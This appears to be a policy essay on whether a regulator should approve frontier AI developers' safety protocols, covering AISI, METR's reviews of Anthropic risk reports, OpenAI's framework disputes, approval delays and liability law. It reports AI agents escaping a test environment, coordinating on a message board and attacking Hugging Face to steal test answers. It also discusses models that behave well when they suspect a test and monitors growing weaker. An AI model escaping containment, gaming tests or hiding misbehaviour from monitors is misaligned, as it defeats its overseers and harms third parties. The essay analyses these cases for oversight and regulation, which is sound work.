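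The plan that ControlAI describes is effectively a safety protocol, so the training licence would combine protocol approval with a model licence. The regulator would refuse some licences regardless of the plan's quality, because ControlAI also proposes banning AI systems that improve other AI systems or surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

The practical argument for choosing AISI is that it already has the expertise and access. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. A new regulator would start without the staff or relationships. It would probably try to hire from AISI, which might leave Britain with two weak teams instead of one good one.

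Ministers had said they would put AISI on a statutory footing, and ControlAI presents the change as part of that promise. But a statute can just as easily create an independent research body, as *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends. The paper, which drew on industry, academia and civil society, argues that AISI should not become a regulator because it would lose its trusted position and its productive relationship with companies.

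Suppose developer B's engineers find a serious weakness in their safeguards two weeks before a release. They might call AISI for help the same afternoon if it is a research partner, but if it can suspend B's protocol, B's lawyers will want to read the message first. A law can require B to hand over test results, but it is hard to require engineers to mention their suspicions. Braithwaite's proposal kept routine compliance reports confidential for much the same reason.

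It is hard to know how much candour AISI would lose. For over thirty years, oil companies have dealt with a regulator that can shut them down, and they still bring it designs early, because the law requires it and late changes are expensive. The position paper also weakens its own argument by proposing that AISI share relevant information with regulators, partly to help them hold developers to their safety commitments. B's lawyers would worry about that too. The events of September showed that companies may withdraw access even from a body with no power over them.

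Enforcement also differs from research, where an uncertain finding can be published and corrected later. An official reviewing a protocol has to decide by a deadline and, if refusing it, give reasons that will survive an appeal. In the United States, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, an agency that changes binding rules must also give notice, take comments and justify each change. AISI could hire lawyers and case officers to do this, but its leaders would then spend much of their time on disputes.

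### Marking its own work

An institute that helps to write a protocol may be reluctant to find fault with it. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. AISI also maintains Inspect, a free testing tool that other governments' institutes use. If B builds its protocol from AISI's guidance and runs its tests on Inspect, an AISI reviewer who calls the result inadequate is partly criticising colleagues' work. In the United States, OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it measures.

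This objection is weaker against general guidance than against private advice. HSE publishes the principles by which it assesses offshore safety cases, and companies benefit from knowing them in advance. The conflict becomes serious when an official has told one developer that a particular test is sufficient and later has to judge that test. The institute could keep advisers off the reviews of companies they have helped, though that is difficult when only a few of its staff understand biological safeguards.

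### Letting an institute advise and another body decide

Parliament could avoid some of these problems by dividing the work. AISI would test B's models, read its protocol and write an opinion, and a separate regulator would accept or refuse the protocol. The Tony Blair Institute's paper suggests the National Data Guardian as a model for AISI. The Guardian is legally independent of the health department and produces guidance on health data, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. The paper also suggests that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and that ministers could perhaps hold interim powers.

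Parliament could also assign different bodies to fill the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in British law. For instance, it could let the regulator demand a model and send it to AISI for testing, which would give AISI reliable access without requiring it to punish anyone.

American proposals divide the work in several ways. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, NIST would set standards, and both government and outside groups would test models against them. The framework left the means of enforcement for later. A committee aide suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need the government's national security experts, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI impose limits on developers but would let the Commerce Secretary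 block a release.

Under any such split, the deciding body has to understand the advice. If AISI writes that two days of testing is too short and B sends a forty-page rebuttal, a regulator without its own specialists can only pick the side it trusts more. It would probably follow AISI nearly every time, so companies would treat AISI as the real judge and share information accordingly. A small technical staff at the regulator, perhaps ten people, would reduce the problem. The regulator should also publish its reasons when it rejects AISI's advice, because otherwise ministers could overrule the experts without anyone noticing.

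### What METR could judge from outside

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most useful evidence on whether an outsider can judge a protocol's adequacy. In a risk report, a company argues that the danger from particular models is low, while a protocol describes how the company will manage such dangers. But a protocol is adequate only if following it would keep the danger low, so an approver would need skills similar to a risk report reviewer's.

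METR has shown that an outsider can find a poor argument. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A regulator could have reached the same conclusion and withheld its acceptance until it received the revision.

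The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, was harder to assess. It is 186 pages long, and its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight main claims. The third is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone undetected. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, none stronger than "unlikely". Together they support the stronger conclusion only if they are reasonably independent. If models behave well because they recognise tests, reassuring results from earlier models and from the latest assessment could be wrong for the same reason. An approver would have to look for such shared weaknesses throughout the report.

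The report was public by 14 August (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

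METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

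A regulator could hardly turn METR's review into a simple yes or no. The review would support approval if the legal test were whether the models were too dangerous to use, but it would give little support if the test were whether the safeguards were adequate, because METR's agreement did not depend on the safeguards. A regulator could accept the protocol for models of limited capability and set the point at which acceptance lapses. It would also have to insist on unredacted documents and refuse to let any developer veto its findings.

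More access did not remove the uncertainty. For a separate study, METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure. With this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

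A regulator should therefore ask every developer what it will do when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. B's protocol could require B to treat a plausible crossing as a real one until an outside reviewer agrees that the model has not crossed the threshold. A reviewer can check for that clause without resolving the scientific dispute.

The public would have trouble checking the regulator's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator would have to protect much of the same information, so its published reasons might leave out the facts behind its decision.

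### Models that suspect a test

Most protocols depend on tests, and a test of a model's behaviour is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic had already listed this kind of awareness as a limitation in its August report and acknowledged that the problem might be more common than the company believed.

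A regulator has to allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, although suspicion doesn't prove this and some models may be equally suspicious in ordinary use. Suppose B runs 1,000 tests of whether its model tries to evade oversight and sees no attempts. Normally, B could be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. But if the model suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 runs are informative. B could then be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent when the model doesn't suspect a test.

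An approver could refuse any protocol that treats a clean result as a pass without measuring how often the model suspected it was being tested. It could also require evidence from real use inside the company, where the model has less reason to expect a test. That would mean relying more on monitoring, which often uses one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A regulator that accepted B's monitoring plan in January would need to check by summer whether the monitors still worked, for example by having outside testers plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors caught.

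## Whether developers keep protocols that no regulator has approved

A regulator's approval would add little if developers already wrote demanding protocols and followed them. SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their protocols since January 2026, so there are about eleven months of evidence. A developer can break a clear promise, weaken a promise before it has to keep it, or never make the promise. The public record contains good evidence of weakened and missing promises and less evidence of broken ones, but broken promises are easier to hide.

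### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the framework's high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

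OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI read the clause as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI said it had tried to make this clear in the safety report it published with the model.

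OpenAI may always have intended the narrower reading, but it published the clarification with the model, when it had the strongest reason to prefer that reading. To win a penalty, California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that the clause meant something else, and no official is known to have tried. A regulator reviewing the framework in advance could have asked OpenAI which meaning it intended, and the answer would have bound the company before anyone knew which model it would affect.

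### The Hugging Face attack

In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

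SB 53 gave the state very little to do. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. California counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also qualify, under narrow conditions. In a commentary on the state laws, the Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the attack triggered a duty to report.

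OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and the next year asked for a stronger law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for its competitors.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

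OpenAI allegedly promised the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from models during these tests. In the weeks before the attack, staff allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

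No court has ruled on any of this. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That response may well be true, but it does not address whether OpenAI supervised its tests as it said it did. In a report on 26 August, the company had acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

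Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. Under SB 53, the penalties for 80 violations could reach $80 million. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation of the older law, so the final sum could be far larger than $400,000.

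Bonta probably chose the older law because it covers misleading statements and unfair practices of all kinds, whereas under SB 53 the state would have to identify a duty in the statute or a clause in the protocol that OpenAI had broken. The state could still raise a violation of SB 53 in the case, since the older law forbids any "unlawful" business practice. But California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 by early December, so nobody knows how strictly a court would read a developer's protocol. New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their own protocol rules, which had not taken effect.

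Other plaintiffs and officials have avoided the question. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. They argue in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. If they are right, a company could follow its protocol perfectly and still endanger the public.

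### Pauses that no regulator ordered

The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves also comes from OpenAI. On 18 August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also paused some internal work on Astra because the model had reached a critical safety threshold, according to Fortune. After a research model reached the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

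These pauses are more convincing than a well-written protocol because the company lost time while its competitors kept working. OpenAI may also have kept a promise with the Astra pause. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework called for halting further development at the "Critical" level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. If that clause still applied, it seems to have had some effect, although OpenAI stopped only part of the work.

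No regulator ordered the pauses, but OpenAI was under official pressure. California legislators had questioned officials about the attack eight days before the August announcement. The attorney general announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, the day before training resumed. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to be seen acting carefully, so the pauses don't show how OpenAI would behave without official scrutiny.

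OpenAI also decided on its own when it was safe to restart. An approved protocol could have set binding conditions for restarting, or required a regulator's consent. It would probably not have made OpenAI stop sooner, because the company had to notice the problem first.

### How three developers rewrote their protocols

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The table compares one important revision from each of three companies.

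| Revision | Added or tightened | Loosened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New research categories for risks such as a model hiding its abilities | Persuasion dropped from the tracked risks; safeguards may be reduced if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Other company policies cover persuasion; a competitor's release can change the overall risk |
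| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; safety case reviews for some large-scale internal uses | No major commitment | Internal use can be risky too |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports that outsiders can review | Commitment to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers do | If careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |

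OpenAI's competitor clause required the company to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's change was bigger, because its 2023 policy had promised a pause if safeguards fell behind.

Developers sometimes revise their protocols in opposite directions. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Either company might have had the better argument, but nobody with authority over both had to ask why they disagreed.

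All three companies' protocols now let them take competitors' actions into account. This is defensible, because one developer's pause may achieve little if another releases the same capability the following week. But if every developer's safeguards depend on its competitors', one careless company can weaken them all.

SB 53 can't explain most of these revisions, because two of the three came before it took effect, and Anthropic attributed its February change to competitors rather than legal risk. The revisions are better evidence that competition weakens developers' promises than that lawyers make them vague, but three revisions are too few to establish a trend.

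The timing of a change to a protocol can matter as much as its wording. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security level, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that level to. SB 53 would now require Anthropic to publish and justify such a change within 30 days, but Anthropic could still release the model.

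Companies can also drop promises that were never in a protocol. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until OpenAI restores an earlier commitment to devote 20 percent of its resources to safety research. SB 53 requires developers to follow only their protocols.

### Promises that developers never made

Published comparisons of protocols mostly identify commitments that the protocols lack. Four of the twelve policies METR compared include no conditions for halting development, so those companies could continue developing a dangerous model without breaking any commitment to halt.

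The median protocol scored about 18 percent on the criteria that Stelling and colleagues drew partly from aviation and nuclear power. A company with a low score may still be careful, because some of these criteria may suit aircraft better than AI models, and the company may do more than it writes down. But a protocol that omits most of what other dangerous industries require is easy to follow, so perfect compliance with it would be very little evidence of safety.

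The scores also can't measure whether safeguards work. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to the models about how to behave. A company could describe either method clearly, follow its description exactly and still fail to contain a capable model.

### What outsiders cannot see

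According to the state of California, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Not every incident necessarily broke a protocol, and the law may not have required OpenAI to report them. But if the state's figures are right, an outsider trying to judge whether the company kept its promises would have missed most of the relevant evidence.

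The company's records can also be incomplete. If OpenAI first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, an auditor who checked OpenAI's files that week might have found nothing wrong. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intentions" when the risks require verified compliance.

Most of the allegations concern OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that it is the worst offender, because its accident was unusually public and investigators then asked it questions they may not have asked others. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes. In September, Bonta said his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). A developer that has disclosed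 nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have poor monitoring.

### Which remedy suits which failure

Approval would help most with weakened and missing promises, while broken promises mainly call for inspection and penalties.

| Failure | Penalty | Audit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a clear promise | Deters it, if the breach is likely to come to light and the fine is large enough | Can find the breach, if the company noticed and recorded it | Adds little, apart from making the promise clearer |
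| Weakening a promise | No use if the law allows the change | Can report the change but not stop it | Regulator can refuse the change |
| Never making a promise | No use without a separate legal duty | Helps only if the auditor judges adequacy | Regulator can demand the promise, if it knows what to ask for |

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute doesn't fit neatly into any row, because OpenAI had made a promise whose meaning was unclear. Approval would probably have helped. A larger penalty would have made the disagreement more expensive without settling what the promise meant.

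Approval alone would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could have accepted a protocol in which the developer promised isolated test environments and constant monitoring, and the agents could have escaped anyway. A yearly audit would probably have come too late. The regulator would have needed inspectors who tried to break out of the test environment themselves, or a rule that developers report every escape within days, even if it hurt nobody.

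Anthropic's February revision is the clearest case for approval, because the company openly withdrew a commitment and no American regulator could refuse the change. However, a regulator that held Anthropic to its old promise while letting competitors write weaker ones would have created the problem Anthropic described. To avoid this, the regulator would have had to require a similar commitment from every developer it supervised, and developers in other countries would still have been free to continue.

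## Delay, political discretion and legal shelter under an approval regime

A regulator with the power to refuse Anthropic's February revision could also have delayed a good revision for months, or refused one because the president was angry with the company. If the regulator approved a bad protocol, the developer might later cite that approval in court to defend itself against people its model had harmed. Braithwaite counted delay and capture among the weaknesses of his own regulatory model, and both look more serious for AI than they did for coal mines.

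### How long a developer would wait

Suppose a regulator supervises five developers, each developer revises its protocol four times a year, and each review takes 60 days. The regulator then conducts 20 reviews a year, with about three open at any time. Each developer has a draft pending for 240 days a year, or 66 percent of the time.

The burden falls sharply if only material changes need approval. Anthropic's record gives a rough idea of how many changes would qualify. It had revised its policy eight times by July 2026, and at least two revisions clearly weakened it, one by narrowing the security level in May 2025 and the other by dropping a commitment in February 2026. One in four is a low estimate of the share of revisions that are material, because a large addition can be material too. The last column of the table assumes that the regulator's questions pause the review period for another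 30 days.

| Revisions that need approval | Reviews a year, all five developers | Time each developer has a draft pending, 60-day review | Same, 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 | 240 days (66%) | 360 days (99%) |
| Two of four | 10 | 120 days (33%) | 180 days (49%) |
| One of four | 5 | 60 days (16%) | 90 days (25%) |

Four revisions a year is on the high side. Anthropic has averaged about three versions a year, OpenAI took sixteen months to replace the first version of its framework, and Google DeepMind released version 3.1 seven months after its September 2025 revision. But developers can speed up suddenly. At Anthropic's pace in early 2026, the regulator would receive each draft before it had finished reviewing the previous one.

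Developer B can keep training and releasing models under its old protocol while a draft is pending. The delay matters when a release depends on the new wording, for instance because the old text requires a test that makes no sense for a new kind of model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and gave GPT-5.6 a limited release in late June. If versions 5.4 and 5.5 came out in between, as the numbering suggests, a new model appeared about every seven weeks. At that pace, a competitor could release a new model while B waited for a single sixty-day review.

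B can avoid much of this by applying early, since it usually knows months ahead that an unusual model is coming. It can't do so when the problem first appears in the last week of testing. For those cases, a statute could offer a ten-day review of a single clause. But an official with ten days to review a forty-page submission will be tempted to accept it, so the ten-day review should exclude any change that removes a safeguard. The statute should also limit how often officials may pause the 60-day deadline, or the deadline will do little to prevent delay.

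### Safety changes that wait for permission

Waiting for approval can also delay a better safeguard. Suppose B's protocol names a test environment, and in March an engineer discovers that AI agents can escape from it. If the regulator takes until May to approve a replacement, B must stop testing, keep using the faulty environment until then, or break its protocol by switching early. B might also put off applying, because officials could use a new submission to reopen clauses they accepted last year.

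No frontier developer has worked under such a rule, so nobody knows how often this would happen. American drug law has dealt with a similar problem. A drug company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to change a label, but it can strengthen a warning as soon as it has applied, without waiting for approval. An AI statute could treat tighter safeguards the same way.

Many revisions tighten some requirements and loosen others, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. B might want to replace four weeks of attacks by human experts with one week of automated attacks that it believes would find more weaknesses. If B is wrong, the change would weaken testing. B could run both tests until the regulator decides, which is safe but expensive.

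Letting B tighten a safeguard at once but making it ask permission to loosen it again would also discourage B from trying new safeguards. B's lawyers would advise against them in case one blocked thousands of harmless users and B couldn't remove it for two months. The statute could let B adopt a new safeguard as a trial that lapses after six months unless B makes it permanent. The accepted protocol would remain the minimum throughout.

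### Anthropic's conflict with the executive branch

An official who can refuse a protocol can punish a company that has criticised the government or refused it a favour. Delay may be enough, since another round of questions could make the company miss a release date. The official would give technical reasons, and outsiders who couldn't read the unredacted protocol would struggle to tell whether those were the real reasons.

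The Trump administration's conflict with Anthropic gives some idea of the danger, although it began over a military contract rather than a safety rule. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security. Alternatively, the department might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

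Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department wrote its justification on the next business day.

In August, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by the official negotiating the contract. The day after the designation became final, that official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department had also failed to explain why milder measures wouldn't work. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

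Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government in a parallel case under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That is a real concern for an army that depends on software it can't inspect. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority thought the law required no hostile intent, while the dissenting judge read it as aimed at deliberate subversion.

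On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A second clash concerned Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, the Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June, only days after the release and after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood the concern to be about one jailbreak, and said the demonstration it reviewed had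 exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, a fortnight after the order, officials let some "trusted" American companies use Mythos. By 1 July they had cleared both models.

The June order may have been justified, and no public evidence proves that the earlier quarrel caused it. But without published reasons, outsiders could not confirm the danger or rule out a grudge as the motive.

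Officials did all this without an approval law. Published criteria and a duty to give reasons might have restrained them somewhat, but an approval law would also make it easier for a hostile official to act against a developer. A determined critic could find almost any protocol inadequate, and that claim is much easier to defend in court than the claim that an American company might sabotage its own software.

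Political favouritism is harder to catch than political punishment. A company that loses its approval will sue, but if officials accept another company's two-day test because its owners are friends of the president, there may be nobody with both the evidence and the legal right to object. A statute should therefore require regulators to publish their reasons for acceptances as well as refusals, and let competitors and public-interest groups challenge either kind of decision.

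### How closely courts should review a refusal

Under deferential review, a judge checks whether the regulator followed the required steps, considered the right factors and gave its real reasons, but does not decide whether two days of testing is enough. Under full review, the judge decides that question afresh. Anthropic's draft bill would require full review before the government could block a model. Full review better protects a company from a biased official, but it gives the technical decision to a judge who knows less than either side.

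A court that defers to the government can still rule against it. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but ruled against it because the record was so thin. The D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" on such questions and upheld the government's decision. The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, so the rulings don't isolate the effect of deference, but they suggest that a regulator would fare better in court if it could present a refusal as a national security judgment. It could easily do so for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the main subjects of most protocols. Congress would have to state whether it wanted ordinary review to apply, and could let a judge read any classified evidence in private.

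A sensible compromise would be for courts to defer to the regulator on technical questions but not on the official's motives or fairness. If the regulator refuses B's two-day test after accepting the same test from another company with a similar model, it should have to explain the difference, and a judge can follow that dispute without knowing much biology.

Courts are also slow. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court took 171 days to reach its final ruling, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days despite agreeing to expedite the case. A developer releasing a model every seven weeks would release about four in 200 days. Temporary orders mattered more in practice. The California court blocked the government's measures within three weeks, but the D.C. Circuit declined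 to intervene in April, describing the financial risk to one company as "relatively contained".

A refused protocol should stay out of use during an appeal, so a specialist tribunal that had to rule within 30 days would be a better remedy than a temporary order allowing its use. If the regulator lost, the tribunal could send the protocol back and set a short deadline for a different official to review it.

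Legislators can also make improper refusals less likely by giving the decision to an independent board whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms, publish their votes and lose their jobs only for misconduct. A president would then have to persuade several people, some of them appointed by a predecessor. In the United States this protection may not last, since the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield senior officials from dismissal. The federal bills of 2026 rely instead on the Commerce Department, which issued the June order and whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Parliament could create an independent board more easily, although ministers would probably still appoint its members and set its budget.

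### Approval as a defence in court

Suppose the regulator approves B's two-day test and B follows its protocol exactly. Someone then uses B's model in an attack, and the victims sue B, arguing that a careful company would have tested for four weeks. B replies that a public body approved its test.

In most American states, this reply, known as the regulatory-compliance defence, would help B but would not settle the case. A jury may treat compliance with official rules as evidence of care but can still find that the company should have done more, especially if it knew of a danger it had not reported. A legislature can make the defence much stronger. Michigan, for example, barred most lawsuits over drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration for more than 25 years before repealing the rule in 2023.

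Pre-emption is more powerful because a federal law that overrides state law can end a case before a jury hears it. The Supreme Court extended this protection on 25 June 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about cancer warnings on the weedkiller Roundup. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026), the main question was whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) creates such a requirement when it approves a label. The Court decided by seven votes to two that it does. A manufacturer that uses the approved label is therefore safe from state claims that it should have added a warning, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

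Earlier cases show that the form of approval matters.

| Supreme Court case | What the federal agency had done | Could injured people sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Cleared a pacemaker part as equivalent to an older one, a process that took about 20 hours on average | Yes |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Approved a heart catheter after a full safety review, which took about 1,200 hours on average | Not for failing to do more than the agency required |
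| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Approved a drug's label, though the company could strengthen the warning without waiting | Yes |
| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | Approved a pesticide label without a cancer warning | Not for leaving out the warning |

A thorough review of an AI protocol would be more like the device review in *Riegel* than the one in *Lohr*. Five specialists working for six weeks would spend about 1,200 hours on it, the same as the agency spent reviewing an average high-risk device. Doing the review well would strengthen B's argument that the regulator's decision should be final.

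B would still need a suitable statute. The law firm Dechert thinks *Durnell* applies to other products governed by laws with similar clauses, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) reads it more narrowly, as an application of the pesticide law's own wording. On either reading, the danger for AI comes from combining approval with a broad ban on state requirements. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included such a ban for three subjects but did not provide for federal approval. If Congress kept a ban, widened it to cover safeguards and added approval, B could argue that four weeks of testing was a state requirement different from the federal one. Victims could probably still sue B for breaking its approved protocol, because that claim would not add to the federal requirements.

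Congress can prevent this with a few sentences stating that acceptance of a protocol is no defence to a claim for damages and that the law does not bar such claims. It should add that an accepted protocol is a minimum, which the developer may exceed at any time. A general statement about liability alone may not be enough. American car-safety law said that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a missing airbag because it conflicted with the regulator's plan to let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. In *Wyeth*, by contrast, the drug company lost partly because it could have strengthened its warning on its own. A rule that lets B tighten safeguards immediately would therefore help victims in court as well as improve safety.

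Approval should fully protect B only from fines for doing what an accepted clause required. Otherwise, the ordinary rule, which treats approval as some evidence of care, seems generous enough. B has a fair complaint if it told the regulator everything, did all that the regulator asked and still has to pay, and broader protection could reward honest disclosure. But B must get approval anyway, so it needs no extra reward for applying, and the regulator can punish concealment directly. As long as regulators can't measure the risks well, broad protection would also make victims bear the losses from official mistakes.

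### New companies and open-weight developers

Approval costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. If a developer needs twenty people at $400,000 a year each to write, defend and carry out its protocol, and pays $2 million a year in fees, approval costs it $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1 percent for one earning $10 billion. Two percent is a burden, but a company that can spend over $100 million on computing power for one model can probably bear it. Costs would become a serious barrier if the law covered much smaller models.

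Delay would hurt a new company more than expense would. Established developers can keep releasing models under their old protocols during a review. A newcomer has no accepted protocol, so it must wait for the whole first review, perhaps 90 days, before it can earn income from a finished model. The regulator could shorten this wait by accepting applications while the model is still in training. It could also publish a standard protocol, or let a newcomer copy one it has already accepted, as Braithwaite suggested for small firms.

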